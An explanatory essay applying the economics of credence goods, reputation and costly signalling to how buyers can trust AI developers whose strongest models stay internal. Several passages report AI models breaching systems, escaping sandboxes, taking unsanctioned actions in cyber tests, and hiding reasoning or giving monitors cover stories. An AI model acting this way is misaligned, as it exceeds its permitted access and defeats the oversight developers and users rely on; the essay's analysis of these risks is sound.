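# Reputation and trust in AI developers whose most capable systems users cannot inspect

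## What buyers of AI can and cannot see

An AI developer trains artificial-intelligence models and sells or gives access to them. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI are the best-known American developers, and China has several more. Most customers send requests over the internet to a model on someone else's computers and get answers back. They mostly cannot see how the developer built the model, what went wrong in testing, or what stronger models it keeps for itself. Customers therefore judge a developer largely by results and by its reputation, meaning what others expect of it given its known past conduct. Economists and philosophers were studying this kind of judgment long before anyone sold AI.

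A hospital that wants a model to summarise patient records and draft discharge letters can see a good deal before it signs. It knows the price and can read the scores developers publish from evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. It can run a trial on old records and have its doctors mark the answers. It can also read the news, which covered several incidents in 2026. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described how OpenAI's agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, breached internal systems during testing and hacked into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic and Meta separately reported models escaping from sandboxes, the sealed-off computing environments where developers test them. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, documented 19 unsanctioned actions by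 Anthropic and OpenAI models in cyber tests, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

The hospital would be unwise to rank developers by such a list, because it hears of an incident only if the developer discloses it or an outsider notices. A short list may mean that the developer is careful, or that it does little testing and reports few incidents.

The hospital usually cannot inspect the model's weights, the billions of numbers that are set during training and determine how the model responds. It does not know the training data or the internal test results that the developer chose not to publish. It has no record of safety decisions, such as who objected to a launch and what happened to the objection. It also cannot try models that the developer holds or uses internally but has not released to the public. Some developers, including Meta and several Chinese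 laboratories, have published weights, though few hospitals could learn much from them.

Even after a model is released, ordinary customers may not have access to all of its capabilities. *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in September 2026 that it would at first limit the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of its upcoming Astra model to trusted testers.

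### Qualities that use does not reveal

In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson divided product qualities into two kinds. Buyers can judge search qualities, like the cut of a coat, by inspecting the product before they buy it. They can judge experience qualities, like the taste of a wine, only after buying it. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence qualities, which buyers cannot judge even after using the product.

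Car repair is the standard case. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) explains that a customer whose car runs again knows the fault is gone, but cannot tell whether the mechanic replaced the engine when an adjustment would have been enough, and perhaps not even whether the mechanic replaced anything. Sellers do seem to take advantage of this. The review cites an American government survey that classed more than half of car repairs as unnecessary, and a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely than a doctor or a doctor's relative to have one of seven major operations. Doctors' families are a good comparison because they can judge the advice.

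The properties of an AI model fall into all three classes.

| Property | When the hospital can judge it | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Price, published test scores | Before signing | Search |
| Speed, tone, interruptions of service | In the first weeks of use | Experience |
| Accuracy of summaries that doctors check against the record | In use | Experience |
| Accuracy of summaries that nobody checks | Seldom | Credence |
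| What the developer does with patient data | Seldom | Credence |
| Alignment in rare or unwatched situations | Seldom, if ever | Credence |

Accuracy appears twice because its class depends on how much checking the hospital pays for. Although anyone can read a published score, it is a search quality only in a limited sense because not everyone can tell whether the test was fair.

Alignment is the degree to which a model pursues what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is checking. Daily use reveals alignment in everyday situations, but very little about a situation that comes up once in a million requests, and the hospital cannot see what the model does when unobserved. The hospital's problem differs slightly from that of the mechanic's customer, who does not know what repair he needs. The hospital knows it wants a model that behaves the same whether or not anyone is watching,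 but cannot find out whether it got one.

Providers commonly charge by the token, a fragment of text, and customers have to take the count largely on faith. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) treats access to language models as a credence-goods market, in which buyers cannot readily verify what they received. It finds a systematic vulnerability that providers have significant incentives to exploit. Many of the newer providers are small and have less reputation to lose, but size does not guarantee honesty. The same paper notes that car makers falsified emissions data despite heavy regulation.

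Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that the market itself can keep expert sellers of credence goods honest if a few conditions hold. One condition is that either the customer can verify which treatment the seller provided or a liability rule protects the customer from getting too little. Every earlier model they reviewed assumed one or the other. Both are doubtful for AI safety work. A hospital buying an AI system cannot count the weeks of testing behind a launch, and it cannot sue over a failure it never detects. Economists use the term hidden action for conduct the buyer cannot observe, such as skimping on safety work.

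### Why careful sellers may give up

Buyers who cannot tell good products from bad ones will pay only what an average one is worth. Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), named after American slang for defective cars, showed that this can drive out good products until the market collapses.

Suppose three developers sell models that look alike in a trial. The first does thorough safety work and needs $100,000 a year from each hospital to cover its costs. The second does some safety work and needs $65,000. The third does almost none and needs $20,000. A hospital that could tell the models apart would pay up to $120,000 for the first, $80,000 for the second and $40,000 for the third, so each sale would benefit both sides. But the hospital can't tell them apart, and offers the average, $80,000. That doesn't cover the first developer's costs, so it withdraws. The hospital realises that no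 developer that careful would sell at this price, and lowers its offer to $60,000, the average for the other two models. The second developer needs more than that and withdraws too. Only the third is left, and the hospital gets the worst model even though it was willing to pay enough for the best.

In Akerlof's own version, the quality *x* of used cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2, and a car is worth *x* to its owner and 1.5*x* to a buyer. At a price *p* of up to 2, only owners of cars with quality below *p* will sell. The average car on offer then has quality *p*/2 and is worth 0.75*p* to a buyer, so nobody will pay *p*. At a price above 2, every owner will sell, but the average car is worth only 1.5 to a buyer. So no car sells at any price, even though every car is worth 50% more to a buyer than to its owner. Akerlof concluded that the cost of dishonesty includes both what cheated customers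 lose and the honest trade that no longer takes place.

The model needs adjusting to fit the AI market, which has not vanished. A used car's owner cannot change its quality, whereas a developer keeps deciding how much to spend on safety. Buyers can also see speed and everyday accuracy, and will pay for them. A careful developer can therefore stay in the market and shift money from work that customers cannot see to work that they can. This is harder to notice than leaving and may be no better for the hospital. The model does not measure how strong the pressure to make this shift is in practice.

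Akerlof also listed institutions that counteract the effects of uncertainty about quality, such as guarantees, brand names, chains and licences. A brand name works partly because disappointed customers can retaliate by buying less in future. But they can do this only if they discover that the product was poor, and with a credence quality they may not.

### Relying, trusting and being trusted

Most philosophers regard trust as reliance plus something else. Trusting someone leaves a person open to betrayal, or at least to being let down by them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* contrasts this with relying on an alarm clock, which can disappoint people by breaking but cannot betray them.

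Scholars disagree about what trustworthiness requires beyond reliability. The political theorist Russell Hardin argues that trustworthy people take the other side's interests into account because keeping the relationship going is in their own interest. Critics answer that this describes mere reliability, because such a person can safely neglect the other side's interests whenever the other side would never find out. The objection matters to the hospital because a developer that behaves well just to win the next contract has a reason to do so only where the hospital can see.

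Trust also usually concerns a particular action, so the hospital might reasonably trust a developer to keep the service running but not to publish an embarrassing test result.

Being trusted is different from being trustworthy. In *What makes a Good Auditor?*, a 2009 lecture, the philosopher Onora O'Neill complained that public debate dwells on the former and neglects the latter. She cited a 2007 British poll in which 90% of respondents generally trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18% trusted journalists. Those figures measure attitudes and are not evidence of whether any given doctor is honest. Likewise, the number of hospitals that have signed with an AI developer is not evidence that the developer is trustworthy. O'Neill pointed out that trustworthiness is much harder to study because untrustworthy people have to hide what they are. She still thought that someone who knows little about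 computers could sensibly rely on the specification, the brand and the guarantee when buying one, although these indirect methods are fallible.

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) offers a test for separating good indirect evidence from bad. It calls a model trustworthy with respect to a "contract", a stated thing the model should do, if the model is capable of doing it. A user's trust is warranted if it would change when the model's trustworthiness changed. The paper's example is a polished interface, which tends to accompany a good model because both take money. If a doctor trusts a model because of its interface, someone could make the model worse without reducing the doctor's confidence. That trust is unwarranted even when the model happens to be good. The paper points to a case in which an interface could raise doctors' confidence in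 a tool without significantly improving their accuracy.

The same test also applies to the company that makes the model. Trust in a developer is warranted when it rests on evidence that would have looked different if the developer were untrustworthy. The hospital's trial on old records is good evidence of everyday accuracy, because a poor model would have failed it. It is weak evidence of how the model behaves unwatched, because a badly aligned model that summarises well would also pass. A promise to put safety first, with nothing to back it, is weaker still because any developer can publish the same words.

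### The models that nobody outside can try

The gap between the AI that developers have and the AI that customers can buy became a public issue in 2026. In August, Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2", which it said showed a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company was using it heavily, along with Mythos 5, for coding, agentic work and data generation, and had no plans to release it. Anthropic said the improvement was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos earlier in the year.

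*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report of 24 November, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said that Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely. According to the sources, the models had proved difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models (general-purpose models at or near the most capable level of their time) for internal use only. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.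 An Anthropic spokesperson said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage.

Some parts of this account are better supported than others. It is clear from public results that stronger unreleased models exist. Mills notes that an Anthropic mathematician used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. The evidence on how hard these models are to control comes mainly from unnamed insiders, although unreleased models were also behind the Hugging Face hack. The sources were also talking about two companies. A hospital that buys from Google, Meta, xAI or a Chinese laboratory cannot learn from them how large the gap is at its own supplier, and has no reason to assume that it is smaller.

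The model the hospital tests may no longer be the one that presents the developer's hardest safety decisions. Unreleased models that write code and generate data can also help build the products the hospital will buy next year. Akerlof's car owner knows whether he is selling a lemon, whereas a developer knows how much safety work it did but may be unsure what the work achieved. Mills's sources said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or give monitors a cover story, and one researcher expected models smarter than people to "be able to trick us successfully". If that is right, a developer could honestly vouch for a model and be wrong, so the hospital has to ask about the developer's competence as well as its motives.

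There are five main views on what buyers can rely on when they cannot inspect a developer's most capable systems. The first is that reputation is enough, because a developer that wants repeat business has too much to lose from carelessness. The second is that buyers should look for costly signals, which are acts that are practical for a trustworthy developer but too burdensome for an untrustworthy one to copy. The third is that a reputation for safety is mostly marketing and deserves little weight. The fourth is that independent auditors with access to non-public information should check developers' claims. The fifth is that proof, openness or law should replace trust altogether.

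## The view that reputation keeps developers careful

A developer that hopes to sell to the same hospital for twenty years has a reason to do its safety work properly, even if nobody at the company cares about safety for its own sake. If the developer is careless, the hospital might find out, stop buying from it, and tell other hospitals why. Economists have long thought that the fear of losing future business can partly substitute for courts and inspectors. Adam Smith noted in 1776 that goldsmiths earned more than many workmen of equal or greater skill, and attributed this to the precious metals that customers entrusted to them. Higher pay gives a goldsmith more to lose by stealing the gold.

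Klein and Leffler (1981) modeled this idea in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*. Their model leaves out almost everything else that might keep a seller honest, so no court enforces promises about quality, and managers want only money. But it assumes that anyone who gets a poor product tells all other buyers without effort or expense, and that from then on nobody pays that seller for quality they can't check in advance.

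### Why a good name needs a profit behind it

Klein and Leffler found that even then, sellers will cheat if competition is perfect. Competition pushes the price down to the cost of making a good product, so an honest seller earns no more than it could in another business. It can therefore gain by cheating once, because losing every customer afterward costs it nothing. Buyers foresee this and pay only for the lowest quality they can verify before buying.

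Buyers can solve this problem by paying more than the good product costs to make. The seller then earns extra profit year after year and has that to lose. Klein and Leffler liken this premium to "protection money". A hospital that bargains away its supplier's extra profit may also remove the supplier's reason to be careful.

High profits attract new firms, but the price can't fall without buyers losing confidence. Sellers compete instead by spending money on things that lose their value if the seller's reputation is ruined, such as a logo, an ornate sign or a carpet cut to fit one shop. The brand then works as a "hostage" that the seller has paid for and forfeits by cheating. On this account, buyers can learn something from a celebrity endorsement even if the celebrity never uses the product, because it shows that the seller has spent money that only years of further sales can recover.

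Klein and Leffler add that long contracts with suppliers can also serve as a hostage if the seller can't easily get out of them. AI developers have some very large ones. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) goes through the S-1 that Anthropic filed in October 2026, the form a company files in the United States before it first sells shares to the public. He puts the company's commitments to buy computing capacity at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic needs paying customers to meet these commitments. How much of the $800 billion serves as a hostage depends on the resale market, since Anthropic would not forfeit capacity it could sell to a rival.

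### The condition for staying careful

A little algebra shows how valuable a reputation must be to keep a developer careful. Suppose a developer can save an amount *s* now by skimping on safety work. Its customers find out with probability *d*. If they do, they leave for good, and the developer loses *m*, the profit its reputation brings in each year.

At an interest rate *r*, an income of *m* a year for ever is worth *m*/*r* today, because a deposit of that size would pay *m* a year in interest. Skimping therefore gains the developer *s* and costs it, on average, *d* times *m*/*r*. It stays careful if the cost is at least as large as the gain:

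*d* × *m*/*r* ≥ *s*, which is the same as *m* ≥ *r* × *s*/*d*.

Suppose skipping some tests saves $10 million and the interest rate is 10%. If customers always find out, a margin of $1 million a year is enough to keep the developer careful, because at 10% that income is worth $10 million today. The margin needed rises quickly as discovery becomes less likely.

| Chance that customers find out | Yearly margin needed |
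|---|---|
| 100% | $1 million |
| 50% | $2 million |
| 10% | $10 million |
| 2% | $50 million |

A developer that plans to skimp every year until someone catches it faces the same condition. It saves more in total, but it runs the risk again each year.

The economist Carl Shapiro reached this result in a different way. His working paper *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (1980), which he revised and published in 1983, shows that the price of a good product must exceed its cost by the interest rate times the saving from cutting quality to the minimum. When buyers may fail to notice poor quality, he divides the interest rate by the chance that they do notice. He gives a product's safety features as an example of something buyers find hard to detect even after purchase.

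Shapiro also explains why these profits need not be unfair. A new firm has no reputation, so it has to sell good products at the price of poor ones until buyers learn that its products are good. Its later profits only make up for that early loss.

### What makes the incentive stronger

If the margin grows at a rate *g*, its value today is *m*/(*r* − *g*), so 5% growth halves the starting margin the developer needs, from $50 million to $25 million in the last row of the table. Klein and Leffler likewise found that firms with growing demand need smaller premiums because they have more future business to lose.

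Large AI developers look well placed by this measure. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's revenue reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 45% in three months, with an adjusted operating margin of 11%. At that rate, it would make about $7.4 billion of profit a year. If all of that profit depended on the company's reputation and never grew, the reputation would be worth about $74 billion at a 10% interest rate, and a 2% chance of losing it would cost the company about $1.5 billion on average. Few skipped tests save that much, although launching a major model some months early might. The estimate also favors the reputation view by assuming that every customer would leave and never come back.

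How soon customers discover poor quality matters, as well as how likely they are to discover it. Shapiro (1982), in *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation*, argued that reputation can only work imperfectly, because it rewards good quality after a delay. In the example, suppose customers are certain to find out, but only after five years, and the developer gains $10 million in each of those years. The margin it needs then rises from $1 million to about $6.1 million. A developer whose models fail visibly within weeks therefore has a much stronger reason to be careful than one whose mistakes surface years later.

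Regulation can support reputation by setting a legal minimum for quality, which limits how much a seller can gain by cutting it. If a rule required $6 million of the $10 million of safety work, the developer could save only $4 million by skimping. At a 2% chance of discovery, the margin needed would fall from $50 million to $20 million. Shapiro found that minimum standards benefit buyers who want high quality, by lowering the premiums they pay, but hurt some buyers who wanted something cheaper.

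The formula also gives different results for different kinds of company. Google and Microsoft sell AI under names they use for many other products. Klein and Leffler argue that this strengthens the incentive if customers who receive one bad product buy less of the whole range, because a bad product then puts all the firm's sales at risk. Rasmusen (2012), in *Leveraging of Reputation through Umbrella Branding*, found that only a firm with a monopoly in at least one product can extend its reputation in this way. That might fit Google better than a start-up that sells only AI. A developer that gives its weights away earns nothing directly when a hospital runs the model on its own computers, so it loses little if the hospital stops. This applies to Meta and several Chinese laboratories, at least for the models they publish.

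Reputation can work to some extent even where buyers judge quality badly. Rogerson (1983), in *Reputation and Product Quality*, studied markets in which customers judge quality only imperfectly, even after using the product. Better firms still ended up with more customers, because fewer left dissatisfied and word of mouth brought in others. So the hospital doesn't need to diagnose every fault in a model, as long as customers are dissatisfied more often with worse models.

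### What breaks it

Klein and Leffler built their model for experience qualities, which buyers discover in use. An AI model's behaviour in rare or unwatched situations is a credence quality, so customers may not notice a fault until it is too late. In the formula *d* is then close to zero, and the margin needed grows without limit. If customers had one chance in ten thousand of discovering the skipped tests, the developer would need to earn $10 billion a year from its reputation to resist a saving of $10 million. The likelihood of discovery is disputed, but discovery may be getting harder, and customers can hardly punish a fault that the developer itself has missed. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company told investors its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and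 that its ability to measure how aligned they are "may decline as a result".

Reputation also works only when a firm has future sales to protect. If everyone knows that a firm will close after a certain year, it has no reason to keep quality high in that year, and buyers will refuse to pay for quality. The year before then becomes effectively the last, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier year, back to the present. Klein and Leffler point out that this happens only if buyers know the closing date. If they know only that firms don't last for ever, price premiums can still keep most sellers honest.

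An AI race might create a last period of this kind. Suppose that one developer could get so far ahead that it no longer needed repeat customers, and that the race has a 20% chance of ending each year. Once it ended, a developer's reputation would stop mattering, whether or not that developer had won. This has much the same effect as raising the interest rate from 10% to 30%, so the margin needed at a 2% chance of discovery rises from $50 million to roughly $150 million. The race also makes skimping more tempting, because skimping improves the developer's chance of winning as well as saving it money.

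Some developers seem to think this way. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's S-1 as a plan to build AI that improves itself and a claim that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. Managers who believe that may care more about next year's model than about what hospitals think of them in 2040.

Customers are not planning far ahead. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), Michael Levine, the finance chief of the digital-asset company Fireblocks, said that "you can't make a three- or five-year bet in this space" because any company might leap ahead. If customers will leave for a better model however careful a developer is, being careful protects less of its future income.

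A company can't lose more than it is worth. A developer whose reputation earns it $50 million a year has about $500 million at stake, so its owners would lose no more from an accident that does $50 billion of damage than from one that does $500 million. Victims who were never customers also can't take their business elsewhere. Insurance might make up part of the shortfall, but Nolan quotes Anthropic's warning that after a catastrophe "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may be able to cover the harm.

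### When one developer's accident costs them all

The formula assumes that customers punish the developer that skimped on care. They may instead lose confidence in AI generally, especially if they can't tell which developers are careful. Klein and Leffler note that when buyers can't identify who made a bad product, every firm in the industry loses sales.

Tirole's *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1993; journal version 1996) explores what happens when people judge individuals partly by their group. Its main example is corruption. Employers cannot fully tell whether an official has taken bribes before, so they also consider how officials generally behave. Employers give newcomers the benefit of the doubt if most officials are honest, so newcomers have a good name worth protecting. But if most are corrupt, employers suspect everyone, and an official gains little by being honest.

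In Tirole's model, one bad episode can do lasting damage. If bribes become more tempting for a single period, many officials end up with a stained record and little reason to reform. Their conduct casts suspicion on newcomers, who then gain too little from honesty and turn corrupt too. A one-off crackdown doesn't reverse this, because employers need to see a long enough run of honest years. Tirole presents this asymmetry between damage and repair as an example rather than a general law.

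His groups are officials and employees, and rival companies differ from them because customers know the companies' names. Still, a hospital board that reads about an AI disaster may not care much whose model it was. Anthropic seems to take this possibility seriously. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company's S-1 lists "a significant safety incident involving any frontier AI" among the risks to its business, even if its own models did not cause the incident.

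Shared blame gives a developer more reason to want its rivals to be careful, so it may share safety findings or support rules that bind everyone. Mowshowitz interprets the S-1 to mean that Anthropic won't pace frontier development on its own and wants any such effort to cover the whole industry. But shared blame also gives each developer less reason to be careful itself. A developer's margin is worth less today if a competitor's accident may eliminate it anyway, just as it is worth less when a race may end.

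Tirole also considered workers' incentives inside the firm. A car buyer doesn't know who fitted the brakes, so the worker who did it doesn't personally lose customers if he does it badly. He does good work because the firm may notice if he doesn't, and dismiss him. The same applies to an engineer who decides whether a model needs another week of testing. The company's fear of losing hospitals as customers affects that decision only if managers can tell a thorough test from a hasty one and treat staff accordingly.

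### The argument as developers make it

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls his version of the argument a "race to the top". If one company adopts a good safety practice and customers or staff like it, rivals have to copy it to keep up. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, as both an internal guidebook and an example for other developers. The policy commits the company to stronger safeguards as its models reach set levels of capability. A weakness of the argument is that rivals need only match what outsiders can see, and publishing a similar policy is much easier than doing the work it describes.

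Amodei also thinks that safety directly helps sales. He told Fortune that Anthropic had found "synergies" between its safety work and building models that appeal to companies, because "businesses value trust and reliability". He has an obvious interest in saying so, and whether buyers do reward safety is a separate question. But his reasoning is sound for faults that customers notice, such as when a model ignores instructions or reports an unfinished job as finished, which wastes customers' time. Fixing these faults is alignment work, and it immediately improves the product.

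This reduces *s* in the formula. If $6 million of the $10 million of safety work pays for itself through higher sales, the developer gains only $4 million by skipping all of the work, the same as if a law required the $6 million portion. The remaining saving comes from skipping work that customers never notice, such as testing how a model behaves when its inputs suggest that nobody is monitoring it.

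A bolder argument, made in online debates about AI safety, is that a developer that could prove its model aligned, in a way rivals couldn't copy, would win customers from them. Sceptics compare this to labels for environmentally or socially responsible companies, which seem to have little effect on what people buy. Supporters reply that those labels mostly promise benefits to other people, whereas the buyer of an aligned model benefits personally. Sceptics also object that perhaps fewer than 500 people in the world could check the proof. But most buyers already defer to experts on technical safety, and a regulator or government institute could check the proof for them. A hospital buying the model would then rely on the people who checked the proof instead of on the developer's reputation.

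### What Anthropic told investors

On the front page of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic describes itself as a public benefit corporation and calls this structure consistent with its commitment to AI safety. This legal form requires the company to balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. Further in, according to Ortutay, the company warns that its models could develop too fast for it to put adequate safety measures in place, which could make safety incidents, government intervention or "reputational harm" more likely and hurt the business. Nolan adds that the risk factors cover Amodei's own reputation.

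Ortutay reports that risk factors take up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's filing, compared with 38 of more than 250 in its rival SpaceX's. The length proves little, because companies list risks partly so that investors can't later complain that they weren't warned, and Mowshowitz calls most of what goes into such filings repetitious boilerplate. He also thinks that Anthropic plays down the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety to sound like a normal company. The filing is better evidence that Anthropic considers its reputation valuable than that it will act to protect it.

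An outside analyst also considers Anthropic's reputation valuable. In Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, he says that safety is "central to its brand" and that failures could damage business customers' trust, bring lawsuits and slow deployments. The repeat-sale model implies that a company that promotes itself as safe has more to lose from a scandal than one that never mentioned safety.

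Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon complicates the repeat-sale model, which assumes that customers punish a seller for breaking its word. The company expects to lose business for refusing to drop a restriction on its models. It would not let the US government use them for every lawful purpose, a category that included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War designated the company a national security risk. Nolan reports that Anthropic now warns investors of "significant reputational harm" however the court case ends, because customers may delay purchases, go elsewhere or demand extra protection in their contracts.

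## The view that costly acts can show good intent

Anthropic lost government business after refusing the Pentagon's terms, and it could probably have kept that business by accepting them. A hospital might take the refusal as evidence of good intent, since a developer that cared only about revenue would have been more likely to sign. Supporters of this view advise buyers to look at what a developer has given up, because a sacrifice is harder to copy than a promise. It is difficult, however, to tell which sacrifices a careless developer would also make.

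### What makes a signal informative

The economist Michael Spence worked out the basic condition in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) by studying hiring. Employers can't see how productive applicants will be, but they can see how much education applicants have. Spence imagines one group whose work is worth 1 to an employer and another whose work is worth 2. In his example, education doesn't make anyone more productive, but an amount *y* of it costs the first group *y* in money and effort and the second only *y*/2.

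Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least an amount *k* of education, and 1 to everyone else. Less productive applicants must spend *k* to raise their pay by 1, so they won't bother if *k* is more than 1. More productive applicants spend only *k*/2 for the same raise, which is worthwhile if *k* is less than 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the applicants perfectly. If education cost both groups the same, everyone would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing.

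The same reasoning applies to developers. Suppose that hospitals' trust is worth $100 million in extra contracts, and that a developer can win it by inviting outside testers and fixing whatever they find. This costs a careful developer $40 million, because it has little left to fix, and a careless one $150 million. The careful developer gains $60 million. The careless one would lose $50 million, so it doesn't invite the testers, and hospitals can infer that a developer that does is careful. For such a signal to work, trust has to be worth more than the signal costs a careful developer and less than it costs a careless one.

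Now suppose developers try to win the same trust by delaying a launch for three months, and each loses $60 million in sales. Each still gains $40 million overall, so both delay, and hospitals can't tell them apart. If the delay cost $120 million, neither would do it. No length of delay would distinguish them, because both face the same cost and the same reward. *No Pain, No Gain* (Kirmani and Rao, 2000), a review of research on how sellers signal quality, calls the outcome a pooling equilibrium when good and bad sellers both send the signal.

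A costly act can reward some firms more than others even if it costs them all the same. In *Price and Advertising Signals of Product Quality*, Milgrom and Roberts (1984; journal version 1986) studied advertising that tells buyers only that the seller has spent money. Erdem, Keane and Sun (2008) explain in *A Dynamic Model of Brand Choice* that makers of good products get more repeat sales in this model, so a first sale is worth more to them and they can afford to spend more to win it.

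Suppose trust brings a careful developer $50 million a year for three years, or $150 million in total. A careless developer would earn only $50 million from trust if customers were certain to discover its faults after the first year and leave. A delay costing between $50 million and $150 million would then be worthwhile only for the careful developer, so it would distinguish the two. This range shrinks as discovery becomes less likely.

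| Chance that customers find out | Value of trust to a careless developer | Cost of a delay that separates the two |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $50 million | $50–150 million |
| 50% | $100 million | $100–150 million |
| 10% | $140 million | $140–150 million |
| 2% | $148 million | $148–150 million |

In the last row, the careful developer has to give up nearly everything it gains from being trusted. A delay therefore has the same problem as reputation, because customers seldom discover hidden faults. Inviting testers avoids this problem because a careless developer loses more at the time than a careful one, whatever customers discover later.

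Signalling can also be wasteful. If half of Spence's applicants belong to each group and nobody signals, the employer pays everyone 1.5. With an education threshold of 1.5, the more productive applicants earn 2 but spend 0.75 on education, which leaves them 1.25, and the others earn 1, so everyone is worse off. A hospital has good reason to prefer signals that also improve the model, such as outside testing, to those that only cost money.

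Buyers may not draw the conclusion the theory predicts. Kirmani and Rao report that studies of real markets generally support a link between advertising and quality. But in experiments, consumers did not spontaneously reason like Spence's employer, and they sometimes took very heavy advertising before a launch as a sign of desperation. A hospital might similarly suspect that a delayed model doesn't work.

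### Four ways for a developer to pay

Governments have a similar problem when they want rivals to believe their promises. In 2023, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, published *Decoding Intentions*, by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner. The report takes four kinds of costly signal from research on international relations and applies them to AI.

| Signal | When the developer pays | Example |
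|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test its models |
| Sunk costs | At the start, whatever happens next | A large testing facility |
| Installment costs | In the future, for as long as the commitment lasts | Continuing verification of its systems |
| Reducible costs | At the start, with a chance to recover the money | Research that makes models easier to interpret |

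Tying hands has the advantage that a developer loses nothing if it keeps its word. Product warranties work the same way, since they are expensive mainly for sellers whose products fail. But the owner of a broken fridge knows to make a claim, whereas a hospital using an AI model doesn't know if the developer skipped a test. Companies can also rewrite their promises. In February 2026 Anthropic narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a potentially catastrophic model, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026).

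A careless developer pays as much to build a testing facility as a careful one does, and the facility may go unused. Outsiders learn more over time from costs paid in installments, because they can see when a developer stops paying. Interpretability research, which tries to explain how a model reaches its answers, may come closest to meeting Spence's condition. A developer that uses the results to fix its models recovers some of the money through better products, while one that funds the research for show does not.

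In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) trace the four mechanisms to a 2021 paper by the political scientist Kai Quek. They ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. One obstacle is that an aggressive country may imitate restraint for years if the eventual prize is large enough. Companies might do the same. A $150 million signal would be a small expense for a developer that expects to make $100 billion by winning an AI race.

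Intentions can also change, because new people take charge or the same people come to want different things. A sacrifice in 2022 is therefore mainly evidence of what the company's leaders wanted then. Kirmani and Rao similarly recommend signals where a seller's quality is fixed, and continuing incentives where the seller can change it from one sale to the next. The second case applies to an AI developer whenever it decides how much to test.

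Still, a signal can be useful without removing all doubt. Patell and Guest think restraint is easier to demonstrate if rivals are already unsure of American intentions, because making them somewhat more confident may be enough. Similarly, a hospital choosing between two similar suppliers doesn't need certainty.

### The first Claude and a quarrel at OpenAI

Anthropic had a chatbot, Claude, before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but did not release Claude to the public until March 2023. *Decoding Intentions* classifies the delay as an installment cost because Anthropic gave up possible revenue. The paper concludes that Anthropic showed it was willing to avoid "exactly the kind of frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release seemed to provoke (quoted in The Decoder, *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*).

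The CSET report also considered GPT-4's system card, a document OpenAI published with the model to describe its tests and risks. The report judged that the launch of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed the card as a sign of OpenAI's commitment to safety.

The Claude delay is weaker evidence of good intent than the report suggests. Few people in 2022 foresaw how popular chatbots would be, so Anthropic may have expected to lose much less than it did. A sacrifice is evidence of a company's motives only to the extent that the company knew what it was giving up. As a young company, Anthropic might also have had commercial reasons to wait, and outsiders must rely mostly on its own account of why it did.

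The comparison caused trouble because Toner sat on the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI. Sam Altman, the chief executive, complained in an email quoted by the New York Times that any criticism from a board member "carries a lot of weight". Toner defended the report as an academic paper. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and another director, later testified that he had thought her publishing it was "not far from obviously inappropriate".

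In *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, Hetzner (2024) reports Toner's claim that Altman then lied to other directors to try to push her off the board. Altman reportedly called his approach "ham-fisted" but denied that it was manipulative. The board dismissed him in November 2023. He returned within five days, and Toner left the board. The report was at most one cause of Altman's dismissal. Toner testified that the board acted on "a pattern of behavior" with "no one single cause" (Fortune, 2026).

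Altman's worry about the report makes sense in Spence's terms. An OpenAI director who praises Anthropic puts her position at risk, so readers have more reason to believe her than to believe an Anthropic employee, who takes no such risk.

### Mythos Preview as restraint and as publicity

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too powerful for public release. The Next Web reports that Mythos had found thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities during internal testing. Anthropic limited access to roughly 50 vetted cybersecurity partners under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that defenders could repair their software before attackers had similar tools.

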